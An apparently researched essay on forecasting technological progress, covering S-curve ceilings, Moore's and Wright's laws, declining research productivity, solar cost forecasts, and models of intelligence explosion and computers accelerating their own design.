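*A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis by Wagenvoort (2026), tested how well a curve's ceiling can be estimated from early data. It used 10,000 simulated logistic curves, each with 50 noisy data points and a known ceiling. When the data stopped at 5 per cent of the true ceiling, a method matched to the type of noise gave a median estimate of 0.4 times the true value. Non-linear least squares, a more common method, gave a median of 0.7 times the true value, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times. The estimates remained too low until the data covered 30 to 40 per cent of the curve. Estimates of the growth rate were about right from the start, because early data show how steep a curve is.

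Modis (2007) had already reported the same bias in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*. Drawing on some 15,000 to 20,000 fits to historical data, he warned that all fitting programs tend to set the ceiling too low. He recommended fitting the curve several times, weighting the data points differently each time, and keeping the highest ceiling "within reason". Even with data covering half the curve and errors of 10 per cent in each point, he put the uncertainty in the ceiling at 20 per cent either way.

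Forecasting with an S-curve did not always work. In 2012 Modis wrote that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 per cent of the population, and should not rise much above 67 per cent in the European Union. It is now above 90 per cent in both.

Forecasters also err in the other direction. In *Beyond S-curves* (2022), Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues forecast how many papers researchers would upload in each of 148 scientific fields over three years. They compared S-curves with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts each value from recent ones. The median error was 36 per cent for S-curves and 38 per cent for ARIMA, but the mean errors were 985 and 50 per cent, because the S-curve went badly wrong in a few young fields. Every S-curve contains a growth spurt, and where none had happened yet, the fitting program placed one just after the last data point.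 In a smaller sample that the paper analysed separately, the S-curve's mean error was 35 per cent, against 50 per cent for ARIMA, for fields with two-thirds of their history available.

S-curves therefore forecast reasonably well once growth has clearly begun to slow, when a forecast is least useful. They remain popular. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated technology trends and found that growth curves were among the most common methods, though no method was generally accepted as the best. S-curves fitted to AI progress have the same uncertainty about ceilings.

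### Kurzweil's succession of S-curves

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that progress continues even though individual technologies level off. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) summarises his argument that each technology follows an S-curve, and that as it flattens, a successor that builds on it takes over and rises more steeply. Together, this "cascade of S-curves" produces lasting exponential growth. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns and uses it to predict that human and machine intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s.

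Modis replies that the series of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also flattens. In an earlier piece, *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argues that growth slows between one S-curve and the next, so it isn't a smooth exponential even when a new curve successfully follows the old one.

The history of flight supports each of them in part. *Innovation in civil jet aviation* (2006) explains that propeller blades lose efficiency when their tips approach the speed of sound, and that propeller thrust falls as the aircraft goes faster. These effects limited propeller aircraft, and growth in the speed record fell to 1.4 per cent a year in the late 1930s. Jets then raised the record almost fivefold, as Kurzweil's argument would predict, after the kind of lull that Modis describes. Rockets were the obvious next step, and the X-15 flew at twice the speed of the fastest jet, but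 it had fuel for only a minute or two of powered flight, and no practical aircraft followed it. The gains were also getting smaller, from 3.3 doublings of the record with propellers between 1909 and 1939 to 2.2 with jets.

Modis was right that the total would level off, but knowing this would not have helped a forecaster at the time, because the ceiling of the larger curve is as hard to find from early data as that of any smaller one. A forecast that took the slowdown of 1939 for the final ceiling would have been too low by a factor of almost five, and one that expected another successor in 1965 would have been too high.

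Modis and Kurzweil disagree mainly about where the curve ends. By Modis's account, Kurzweil concedes that the overall exponential will eventually flatten, but so long after the 2040s that it makes no practical difference. Modis expects a much earlier end. He argues that nothing can seriously affect society before it reaches about 10 per cent of its final size, so a trend that already matters has at most about a tenfold increase left, or 14-fold in his most generous example. Aircraft speed breaks this rule. Aircraft fought in the First World War, but the speed record did not pass 10 per cent of its eventual ceiling until 1922, and in 1914 it still had a 17-fold increase to come.

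Kurzweil's defenders could reply that the law is about technology as a whole, and that top speed was the wrong thing to measure. Air travel kept growing after 1976, as flights became cheaper and more frequent. Processor clock speeds later leveled off too, while chips kept improving in other ways. But if supporters may switch to another measure whenever one stops rising, the law can hardly be proved wrong, and it doesn't help predict how long any particular trend will last.

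## Computer chips and the rising cost of each doubling

Engineers use computer chips to design better computer chips, so chips have the feedback that aircraft lacked. Intel's staff drew the layout of its first microprocessor by hand around 1970. Designers now use software that places billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and simulates the chip before a factory makes it. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, which makes chips the standard example of a technology that compounds.

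### What Moore counted

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, who was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In April 1965 he published an article in *Electronics* magazine with a chart of five data points, showing that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year since 1959. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore projected that the doubling would continue until 1975, when a chip would hold 65,000 components.

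Moore's law began as a claim about the number of components per chip at which each component would cost least. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* explains that Moore's figure of 65,000 was this number, not the most components that anyone could fit on a chip. Putting more components on a chip spreads its fixed costs, but beyond some point so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again.

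Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) traced the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 to three sources. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines let engineers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these account for a factor of 640, which leaves a factor of about 100 for cleverer designs that wasted less space. The newest memory chips had hardly any empty space left, so Moore thought engineers had nearly exhausted the gains from cleverer design. He lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, which means a 32-fold increase over a decade instead of a 1,024-fold one. Mollick (2006) contrasts this revision with the law's later reputation as "the only stable ruler" companies could rely on.

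The two-year rate held much better, as a few well-known processors show.

| Year | Processor | Transistors | Clock speed (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,300 | 0.0007 |
| 1989 | Intel 486 | 1.2 million | 0.025 |
| 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 | 125 million | 3.8 |
| 2023 | Apple M3 Max | 92 billion | 4.1 |

From the first row to the last, the count doubled about 25 times in 52 years, far more doublings than any record in the previous sections. The doubling was regular partly because chip companies treated it as a target and, for years, published joint roadmaps of what each supplier had to deliver and when. A company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had to spend whatever it took to keep up.

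### The trends that stopped

Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, doubled every 2.7 years from 1971 to 2004. If it had kept that pace, the 2023 processor would run at about 500 GHz instead of 4 GHz. In 2004 both columns of the table looked equally exponential, but only one kept growing that way.

The reason is the power a transistor uses. In 1965 Moore noted that a smaller circuit can run faster "for the same power per unit area", and in 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule in detail. A transistor's switching power is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), the square of its voltage, and its clock speed. Shrinking every dimension by 30 per cent halves the transistor's area. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.7² by 1.4 gives about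 0.5, so each transistor uses half the power in half the area, and the chip gets no hotter.

By the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage. Transistors leak some current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage at which they switch on by a tenth of a volt increases the leakage roughly tenfold. With the voltage fixed, the same multiplication gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before in half the space, so the heat per unit of area doubles. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004. Chipmakers held clock speeds nearly steady and used the additional transistors to put several processors on one chip, which speeds up a program only if its work can run in parallel. In their textbook, John Hennessy and David Patterson put the growth of single-processor performance at 52 per cent a year from 1986 to 2003 and at about 3.5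 per cent a year by 2018.

The cost per transistor stopped falling later. At an industry conference in 2023, the Google engineer Milind Shah presented estimates that it had hardly changed since about 2012. Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". If Shah's estimates are right, Moore's law by that definition ended more than a decade ago.

Progress in density has now slowed too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production with its newest process at the end of 2025. TSMC says the process fits about 15 per cent more transistors into a given area than the version that entered production two years earlier. According to press reports, a finished wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, costs about 30,000 dollars, up from around 20,000. On those figures, the cost per transistor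 has risen by about 30 per cent.

Manufacturers keep the transistor count rising by using more silicon. Nvidia's H100 processor of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon, and its Rubin processor, announced in January 2026, has 336 billion on two pieces joined together. The count per processor therefore doubled every 1.9 years, close to Moore's schedule, while the count per piece of silicon doubled every 3.7 years. Live Science's *Science history* mentions a chip with 4 trillion transistors, which Cerebras unveiled in 2024. That chip takes up most of a wafer and has more than 50 times the area of the H100, but fewer transistors per square millimetre. Whether Moore's law still holds in 2026 therefore depends on whether one counts transistors per product, per unit of area or per dollar.

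### Eighteen times the researchers

The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling on schedule, but each doubling took more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that a doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

In a working paper, Bloom and colleagues (2017) estimated the number of chip researchers from research spending instead of counting them. They added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment suppliers. For companies with other businesses, they used the share of patents that concerned semiconductors to estimate how much of the spending went to chips. They then divided the total, which included spending on equipment and materials, by the average pay of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired.

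This effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, with estimates ranging from 8-fold to 26-fold depending on which companies and spending the economists included. For Intel alone it rose 347-fold, but Intel was a new company in 1971, with 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending, so its growth is a poor measure of the difficulty of the work. Leaving out firms that later disappeared would also exaggerate the increase, so the economists included companies such as Fairchild.

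Research productivity, the percentage improvement per unit of research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. If it had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have made chips improve 18 times as fast.

### Why steady growth needed growing effort

Charles Jones, one of the study's authors, had published an equation in 1995 that relates these quantities:

dA/dt = c L^a A^(1−b)

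Here A is the level of the technology, L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much faster progress becomes when more people work at the same time. If a = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress; a is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b = 0, a fixed number of researchers improves the technology at a constant percentage rate, as in Kremer's basic model of population and ideas.

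Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, cL^a / A^b. It stays constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which means that

a × (growth rate of L) = b × (growth rate of A)

If b is above zero, steady growth in the technology requires steady growth in research effort. The chip industry's exponential progress therefore depended on companies increasing their research spending exponentially.

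Bloom and colleagues set a to 1. The transistor count grew by about 35 per cent a year (with continuous compounding) and research effort by about 7, so b is 7/35, or 0.2. The return to research r, which is a divided by b, is 5. Each time the industry's cumulative research effort doubled, the transistor count doubled about five times. (Engineers use a similar rule, the learning curve, to relate the cost of a product to how many units they have made.)

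Without the additional researchers, L would have stayed at its 1971 level and, according to the equation, the transistor count would have followed (1 + 0.07t)^5, where t is years since 1971. By 2014 it would have grown about a thousandfold, instead of the three-millionfold that a doubling every two years implies, and by then each doubling would have taken about eight years. With fixed research effort, the growth exponent is p = 1 − b = 0.8, so the growth rate gradually falls. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham, Cheryl Wu and colleagues, cites the same study for the general point that traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, need ever more research effort to keep growth stable.

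### Other fields

Bloom and colleagues applied the method to crops, medicine, individual companies and the whole American economy. The table gives some of the working paper's results.

| Field | Period | Change in research effort | Change in research productivity | b (if a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | × 18 | ÷ 18 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | × 23 | ÷ 52 | 7.2 |
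| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | × 6 | ÷ 12 | 6.8 |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 | −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | × 9 | ÷ 5 | none given |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | × 23 | ÷ 41 | 3.4 |

Research productivity fell nearly everywhere, though not always steadily. Cotton is an exception on the broader measure of research. In cancer research, the years of life saved per published clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006, so research in a new field can get easier before it gets harder. Research productivity also declined in more than 85 per cent of the companies studied. A follow-up by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund (2020), cited on the blog Nintil, used the same approach on companies in China and Germany and also found a decline.

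Chips have by far the lowest positive b in the table. Research productivity for chips fell quickly because research effort grew so fast, and companies kept adding researchers because demand for better chips was growing too. In most other fields, a similar increase in effort produced much less improvement. The paper mentions aircraft speed as a likely case of a high b.

Critics object mainly to measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first one did. The need for 25 times as many researchers is therefore hardly surprising. Productivity measured in transistors added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title for their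 paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, raise a related objection using American farm data. They accept that research inputs have grown, but reject the model used to infer from this that research productivity has fallen. Despite the dispute, a review essay published by the OECD found considerable agreement that a constant research effort has not usually produced constant percentage gains. This finding is relevant to exponential forecasts because they assume such gains.

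### When the technology supplies its own researchers

It is tempting to conclude that falling research productivity rules out an acceleration. But that holds only while the researchers come from outside. Suppose that better chips could do the research themselves, so that research effort rises in proportion to the level of the technology. (Ray Solomonoff asked a similar question about computers in 1985.) Replacing L with A in Jones's equation gives

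dA/dt = cA^(1 + a − b)

The growth exponent p is now 1 + a − b, which is above 1 when a is greater than b. In that case, improvements still get harder to find, but the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

For chips, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, p is 1.8, so each doubling would take 57 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from growth of 35 per cent a year, the first doubling would take about 18 months and the second about 11, and the formula would reach infinity after 3.6 years. For the whole economy, with b at 3.4, growth would slow down even if research effort rose in proportion to productivity. Growth can therefore either speed up or slow down when ideas get harder to find.

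The result for chips does not depend on setting a to 1. A record of steady growth determines only the ratio of a to b, and the test uses only that ratio. If researchers often duplicate one another's work and a is really 0.75, for example, the steady-growth condition gives b = 0.15, so a is still five times as large as b.

Chips would not have to do all the research either. If each doubling of the transistor count raised effective research effort by 15 per cent, the growth rate would hold steady, because 2^0.2 is about 1.15. A larger increase would make it rise. Research effort did grow by about 15 per cent per doubling, and sales of better chips paid for much of it, so part of the feedback loop already ran through the market. But people still did the work, and chip companies had to hire them from a labour force that did not double every two years as transistor counts did.

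There are three reasons to distrust the 3.6-year figure. The measured b already includes the help that engineers got from better computers. Without that help, each improvement would have needed more researchers, so treating chips as both tools and researchers counts some of their contribution twice. Manufacturing also limits the generation time, however many researchers there are, because a wafer spends about three months or longer in a modern factory and a new factory takes years to build. Finally, the calculation assumes that b stays at 0.2 indefinitely, although the smallest parts of a transistor are already only a few dozen atoms across.

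### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, used the history of science to argue against Good's conclusion in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Science is a self-improving system, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. Yet Chollet judged its progress to be "measurably linear". He argued that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, despite having far more physicists. When one part of such a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. In science, researchers spend longer in training, specialise more narrowly and have more colleagues to coordinate with.

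Chollet developed the argument in a later interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. He said that people who call scientific progress exponential usually cite the numbers of papers and patents, which measure how many people work in science. He preferred a study in which the physicist Michael Nielsen had experts rate the significance of major discoveries. The ratings showed no upward trend over a century or more. Chollet also suggested that the steady pace may regulate itself, because when investment falls, easy discoveries accumulate until somebody picks them up. He called all this an intuition, not a proof.

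Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Chollet had written that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor per period. Yudkowsky replied that world economic output is an obvious counterexample, because people have kept finding ways around bottlenecks. He broadly agreed that scientific progress had been linear in recent decades, but blamed bureaucracy and the limits of human brains. Every new scientist has to learn the field from the beginning, whereas a program can be copied with its knowledge intact.

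World output refutes the general claim, but it grew with the help of more workers, machines and researchers, so it doesn't show that a system can keep growing exponentially on constant inputs. Chollet's evidence has a different weakness, because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. Experts can say that one discovery mattered more than another, but nobody has a unit of scientific progress. As with chess ratings, a straight line on one scale can be an exponential on another. If progress is counted in doublings, chips also made linear progress while using exponentially growing resources.

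Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether machines that do research would differ from the tools science already has. Chollet wrote that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Computers and the internet have made scientists more productive without causing an explosion, and he expected the same of AI. Yudkowsky thought brains were the bottleneck and that earlier tools had not removed it. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that in 2017 surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. Go is a weak parallel to science, however, because the program could play millions of games quickly and the winner of each was clear as soon as it ended. An experiment in a laboratory or a chip factory takes far longer.

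In a thought experiment, Yudkowsky also guessed that AI research might speed up only 50-fold if researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster but they could do no new physical experiments. He guessed that computers 1,000 times as fast, used by researchers at normal speed, might speed it up fivefold at most. In Jones's terms, the first guess amounts to an a of 0.57, because 50 is roughly 1,000 to the power 0.57. That value allows for a large loss to bottlenecks. If AI's contribution to research grew in proportion to its level, self-sustaining acceleration would then require b to be below 0.57. Economists have since tried to estimate b for AI from the record of AI software, which the history of physics and a game of Go can't provide.

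## Solar panels and other falling costs

Products other than chips have also improved at a fairly steady percentage rate for decades. In 1956 a solar panel that could produce one watt in full sunlight cost 256 dollars, or about 1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 it cost 82 cents. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives these figures and puts the average fall in price since 1980 at about 10 per cent a year. At the end of 2025 panels sold for about 9 cents a watt, according to an industry roadmap summarised by Human Progress. After inflation, the price has halved nearly 15 times in 69 years.

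Prices fell unevenly. They rose in the mid-2000s, when manufacturers ran short of refined silicon, and then dropped fast enough to return to the trend. They dropped steeply again in 2023 and 2024 because factories could make far more panels than customers wanted. Huang (2026), in *China's solar slump deepens*, reports three straight years of losses across much of the Chinese supply chain, so the 9-cent price is probably below what a panel costs to make. Most European prices were rising again by June 2026 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *European premium PV module prices keep rising, bifacial TOPCon cools off*).

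Battery costs have fallen in a similar way. Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%* puts the drop at more than 90 per cent in a decade, or about 20 per cent a year. Batteries too had a setback in 2022, when lithium became expensive and average battery prices rose for a year.

### Forecasts that were too low

In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. In 2025 alone it added 634 gigawatts, according to IEA figures that Øvrebø (2026) cites in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. For much of the 2010s, the agency's main scenarios showed annual installations staying near their latest level, but installations kept rising, so each new scenario started from a higher level than the last.

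Cost projections had the same bias. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020 from nine teams of climate-economy modellers. On average the teams projected a fall of 2.6 per cent a year, and none projected as much as 6 per cent. Costs fell by 15 per cent a year. At the average projected rate, a solar system would have become 23 per cent cheaper over the decade, but it became 80 per cent cheaper.

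The modellers intended these figures as projections of what would happen under assumed policies, not as forecasts. But Way and colleagues used only the most optimistic scenarios, with strong climate policies and fast innovation, and even in those the projected costs were far too high. Many of the models set a minimum cost for solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below these minimums.

Anyone who had extended the long-run decline of 10 per cent a year would have expected a 65 per cent fall, which is still too small but much closer. Statistical methods can also be too cautious. Tsai and colleagues describe a test on six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than either experts or data-driven methods had predicted.

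### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a study of what aircraft cost to build. Each time the total number built doubled, the cost of one aircraft fell by about the same percentage. This relationship is now called Wright's law, and its formula is

c = c₁x^(−w)

where x is cumulative output (everything made so far), c₁ is the cost of the first unit and w measures how fast costs fall. With w = 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. Our World in Data gives about 20 per cent per doubling for solar panels, while the industry roadmap gives 26 per cent for the years 1976 to 2025.

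The usual explanation for falling costs is that people learn by doing. Workers make fewer mistakes, engineers find better methods, and a larger industry can afford bigger factories and more research. Cumulative output is a rough stand-in for all this effort.

Wright's law relates costs to cumulative output rather than to time. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if output grows exponentially, costs also fall exponentially over time, because the doublings come at regular intervals. For example, if costs fall by 20 per cent per doubling and cumulative output grows by 30 per cent a year, each year contains 0.38 of a doubling. Since 0.8^0.38 is 0.92, costs fall by about 8 per cent a year. The table shows the results for other rates.

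| Growth in cumulative output per year | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 11% | 6 years |
| 30% | 8% | 8 years |
| 10% | 3% | 23 years |
| 3% | 1% | 73 years |

The first row is close to the history of solar power. Way and colleagues found that the energy it supplies grew by 44 per cent a year for 30 years. Under Wright's law, growth at that rate implies that the cost falls by 11 per cent a year, near the 10 per cent that Farmer and Lafond measured. If annual output stops growing, cumulative output still rises, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the cost falls by a smaller percentage every year.

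*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) checked Sahal's result on 62 technologies. Output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and costs had fallen at close to the rate Sahal's reasoning implies.

Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, so solar power has a feedback loop of its own. Each 20 per cent fall in price would have to double annual sales for that loop to keep output growing exponentially without outside help. That is a very strong response, and for much of the period government support drove part of the growth. Germany guaranteed high payments for solar electricity from 2000, long before solar could compete on price, and China later did the same on a larger scale.

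China now requires solar producers to sell their power on the open market, where they earn much less for it than before. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects Chinese installations to fall by 37 per cent this year. It also describes an oversupply of electricity around noon, first in Asia and now in Brazil and many European countries. The IEA expects the world to install 547 gigawatts in 2026, 14 per cent less than in 2025 and the first fall in more than a decade.

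The IEA forecasts 3,600 gigawatts of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031, as Touriño Jacobo (2026) reports in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*. That is about 600 gigawatts a year, with hardly any growth in annual installations. The world had a little under 3,000 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so total capacity would double slightly more than once in six years. If costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling, they would fall by about 4 per cent a year instead of 10. The IEA's forecasting record is a reason to doubt that annual installations will stay flat, but BloombergNEF also expects them to be only slightly higher in 2030 than in 2025.

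Whether slower growth in output would slow the fall in costs depends on what causes the fall. Higher sales lower costs, but lower costs also raise sales, and some improvements come from research that would have happened anyway. The Second World War offers a partial test, because the US government ordered aircraft and ships for military reasons and not because they had become cheap. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer used wartime production records to attribute about half of the fall in costs to accumulated production and half to the passage of time. If that split holds for solar panels, slower growth in output would slow the decline in costs by less than Wright's law implies.

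### Testing the methods on past data

A trend that looks smooth in hindsight may still have been hard to forecast. Researchers test this with hindcasts, in which they give a forecasting method only the data up to a past date and score its predictions against what happened next.

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas for forecasting technology costs, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies. These included chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few others such as beer. They fitted each formula to the data before a given year, forecast all later years, and repeated this for every possible starting year. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a constant percentage fall per year (a generalised Moore's law) did nearly as well. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

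One formula combined Wright's law with a time trend. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. When output rises over time, the data cannot show how much of the fall in cost is due to output and how much to time, and a formula with a separate term for each ends up fitting noise.

The two main laws, Wright's and Moore's, were almost equally accurate because few technologies in the database had a large fall in annual output, which is when the laws' forecasts would differ most. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction. Tests of Wright's law also tend to overstate its accuracy, because they use the output that the industry later achieved, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

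Farmer and Lafond tested only the model in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, using data on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on the six most recent years of prices and looked up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. For horizons of up to 11 years, they found no significant tendency to forecast too high or too low. Further ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although fewer technologies had records long enough to test this. Forecasts became more accurate as they lengthened the records from 4 years to 16, which suggests that rates of improvement are fairly stable. Tests using records of up to 35 years gave similar results, though only five technologies had records that long.

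These results are the best evidence for extending exponential trends. Farmer and Lafond also use them to estimate how far off such a forecast is likely to be.

### How wrong a ten-year forecast can be

Farmer and Lafond modeled the noisy trend in costs as a random walk with drift. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's, falls by the average percentage, and then moves up or down by a random amount. A shock, such as a silicon shortage, shifts all later costs unless another shock happens to cancel it. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of past costs would instead mean treating each departure from the line as temporary.

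To forecast with this model, one takes the latest cost and continues the average rate of the past m years. The variance of the error in the logarithm of cost, T years ahead, is

s²(T + T²/m)

where s is the standard deviation of the yearly random movements. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from the past, because m years of noisy data give only an estimate of the average rate, and any mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast. The terms are equal when T = m. Once a forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back, uncertainty about the trend itself is the larger problem.

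For solar panels, s is about 0.15. With ten years of data, a ten-year forecast has a variance of 0.0225 × 20, or 0.45. The standard deviation is the square root, 0.67, and e^0.67 is about 2. So if the forecast is 40 cents, the price has roughly a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 2 of that, between 20 and 80 cents. The table gives this factor for other cases.

| Years ahead | 5 years of data | 10 years of data | 30 years of data |
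|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Even these factors are too small. The squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Doubling the variance raises the ten-year factor from 2 to 2.6. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a correction for these runs, and the predicted errors then matched the observed ones well.

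Their own solar forecast shows why the correction matters. They started from the 2013 price of 82 cents and used 33 years of data. A continued fall of 10 per cent a year would have brought the price to about 25 cents by 2025. The actual price, in 2013 money, was about 7 cents, although the comparison is rough because the two prices come from different sources. By the simple formula, an error this large should occur about once in 36 forecasts. With the correction, it should occur about once in nine. Sceptics had worried that the price would fall more slowly than forecast, but it fell faster.

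Technologies that improved faster usually had larger random movements in cost. The fastest-improving technology in the data was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by an average of 57 per cent a year, with an s of 0.83. At that s, a ten-year forecast based on ten years of data would have a one-standard-deviation error of a factor of about 40.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about 95 million dollars in 2001 and 7 million in October 2007, so the cost halved about every 20 months. Laboratories then switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and the cost halved every five months, reaching about 7,700 dollars in October 2011. After that, each halving took about 33 months, and in May 2022 the cost was 525 dollars. Extending the 2001 to 2007 trend would have given a forecast of about 14,000 dollars for 2022, while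 extending the 2007 to 2011 trend would have given a hundredth of a cent.

### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil, petrol, maize, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. They applied this test to each technology's full record, including years that the hindcasts then treated as unknown, so a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would pass.

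Leaving out the 13 may not have improved the scores much, since a flat trend is easy to extend. The technologies that never entered the database are a bigger concern. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and output, and products that failed early or never sold in quantity rarely leave such a record. The hindcasts therefore show how reliably a trend continues in technologies that stayed on the market, but not how often a promising new technology starts to follow one.

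According to Way and colleagues, the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, because companies use up the easiest deposits first and better extraction methods only make up for the loss. Oil companies have captured carbon dioxide commercially for 50 years without any fall in cost.

Nuclear power is the hardest case for Wright's law. In the 1970s its output grew about as fast as solar's has recently, so experience accumulated quickly. Yet the cost of electricity from new American plants doubled or tripled. Stricter safety requirements account for part of the increase. Builders also had few chances to repeat the same work, because they assembled each large plant on site, often to a new design, whereas a solar factory makes millions of identical panels. Unlike expert forecasts of solar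 costs, which were too high, American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Coal-fired electricity followed the pattern for part of the twentieth century, as power stations became cheaper and more efficient. The pattern ended because fuel eventually made up most of the remaining cost, and fuel was not getting cheaper. Solar panels could run into a similar limit. The 9 cents a watt covers only the panel, and the costs of mounting, wiring and connecting it have fallen more slowly. Those costs now make up most of the price of a solar installation and would remain even if the panels were free.

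## A model in which computers speed up their own design

People did nearly all the research behind better chips and cheaper solar panels, and they did not think any faster as their products improved. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out what would happen if computers took over the research on computing. The researchers would then run on the machines they were improving, so each improvement would speed up the work on the next.

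### Two years, one year, six months

In a simple version of the idea, Ord supposes that computing speed doubles every two years and that AI systems take over all the work this requires. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. After 3 years and 9 months, computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. Because 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on add up to 4, the model gives an infinite speed at the end of year four.

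Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a continuous model that started more slowly and also depended on money. He took the computing power that a dollar could buy to double about every four years. He assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, so a community twice as large would need only two years. His equations are

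dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

where c is the size of the community, x is computing power per dollar and R is annual spending on AI researchers. Both c and x start at 1, and 0.173 is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 4. With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists provide.

Solomonoff calculated that at that level of spending, the community becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of the budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5 years. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long because falling prices soon matter more than the amount spent. Once c is large, the two equations together give growth with p = 2, as in Kremer's model of population.

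Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations would break down before that date, but he thought growth of at least 100-fold in the 11 years was very likely. Such growth required computing to keep getting cheaper. For technologies nobody had discovered yet, he admitted, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

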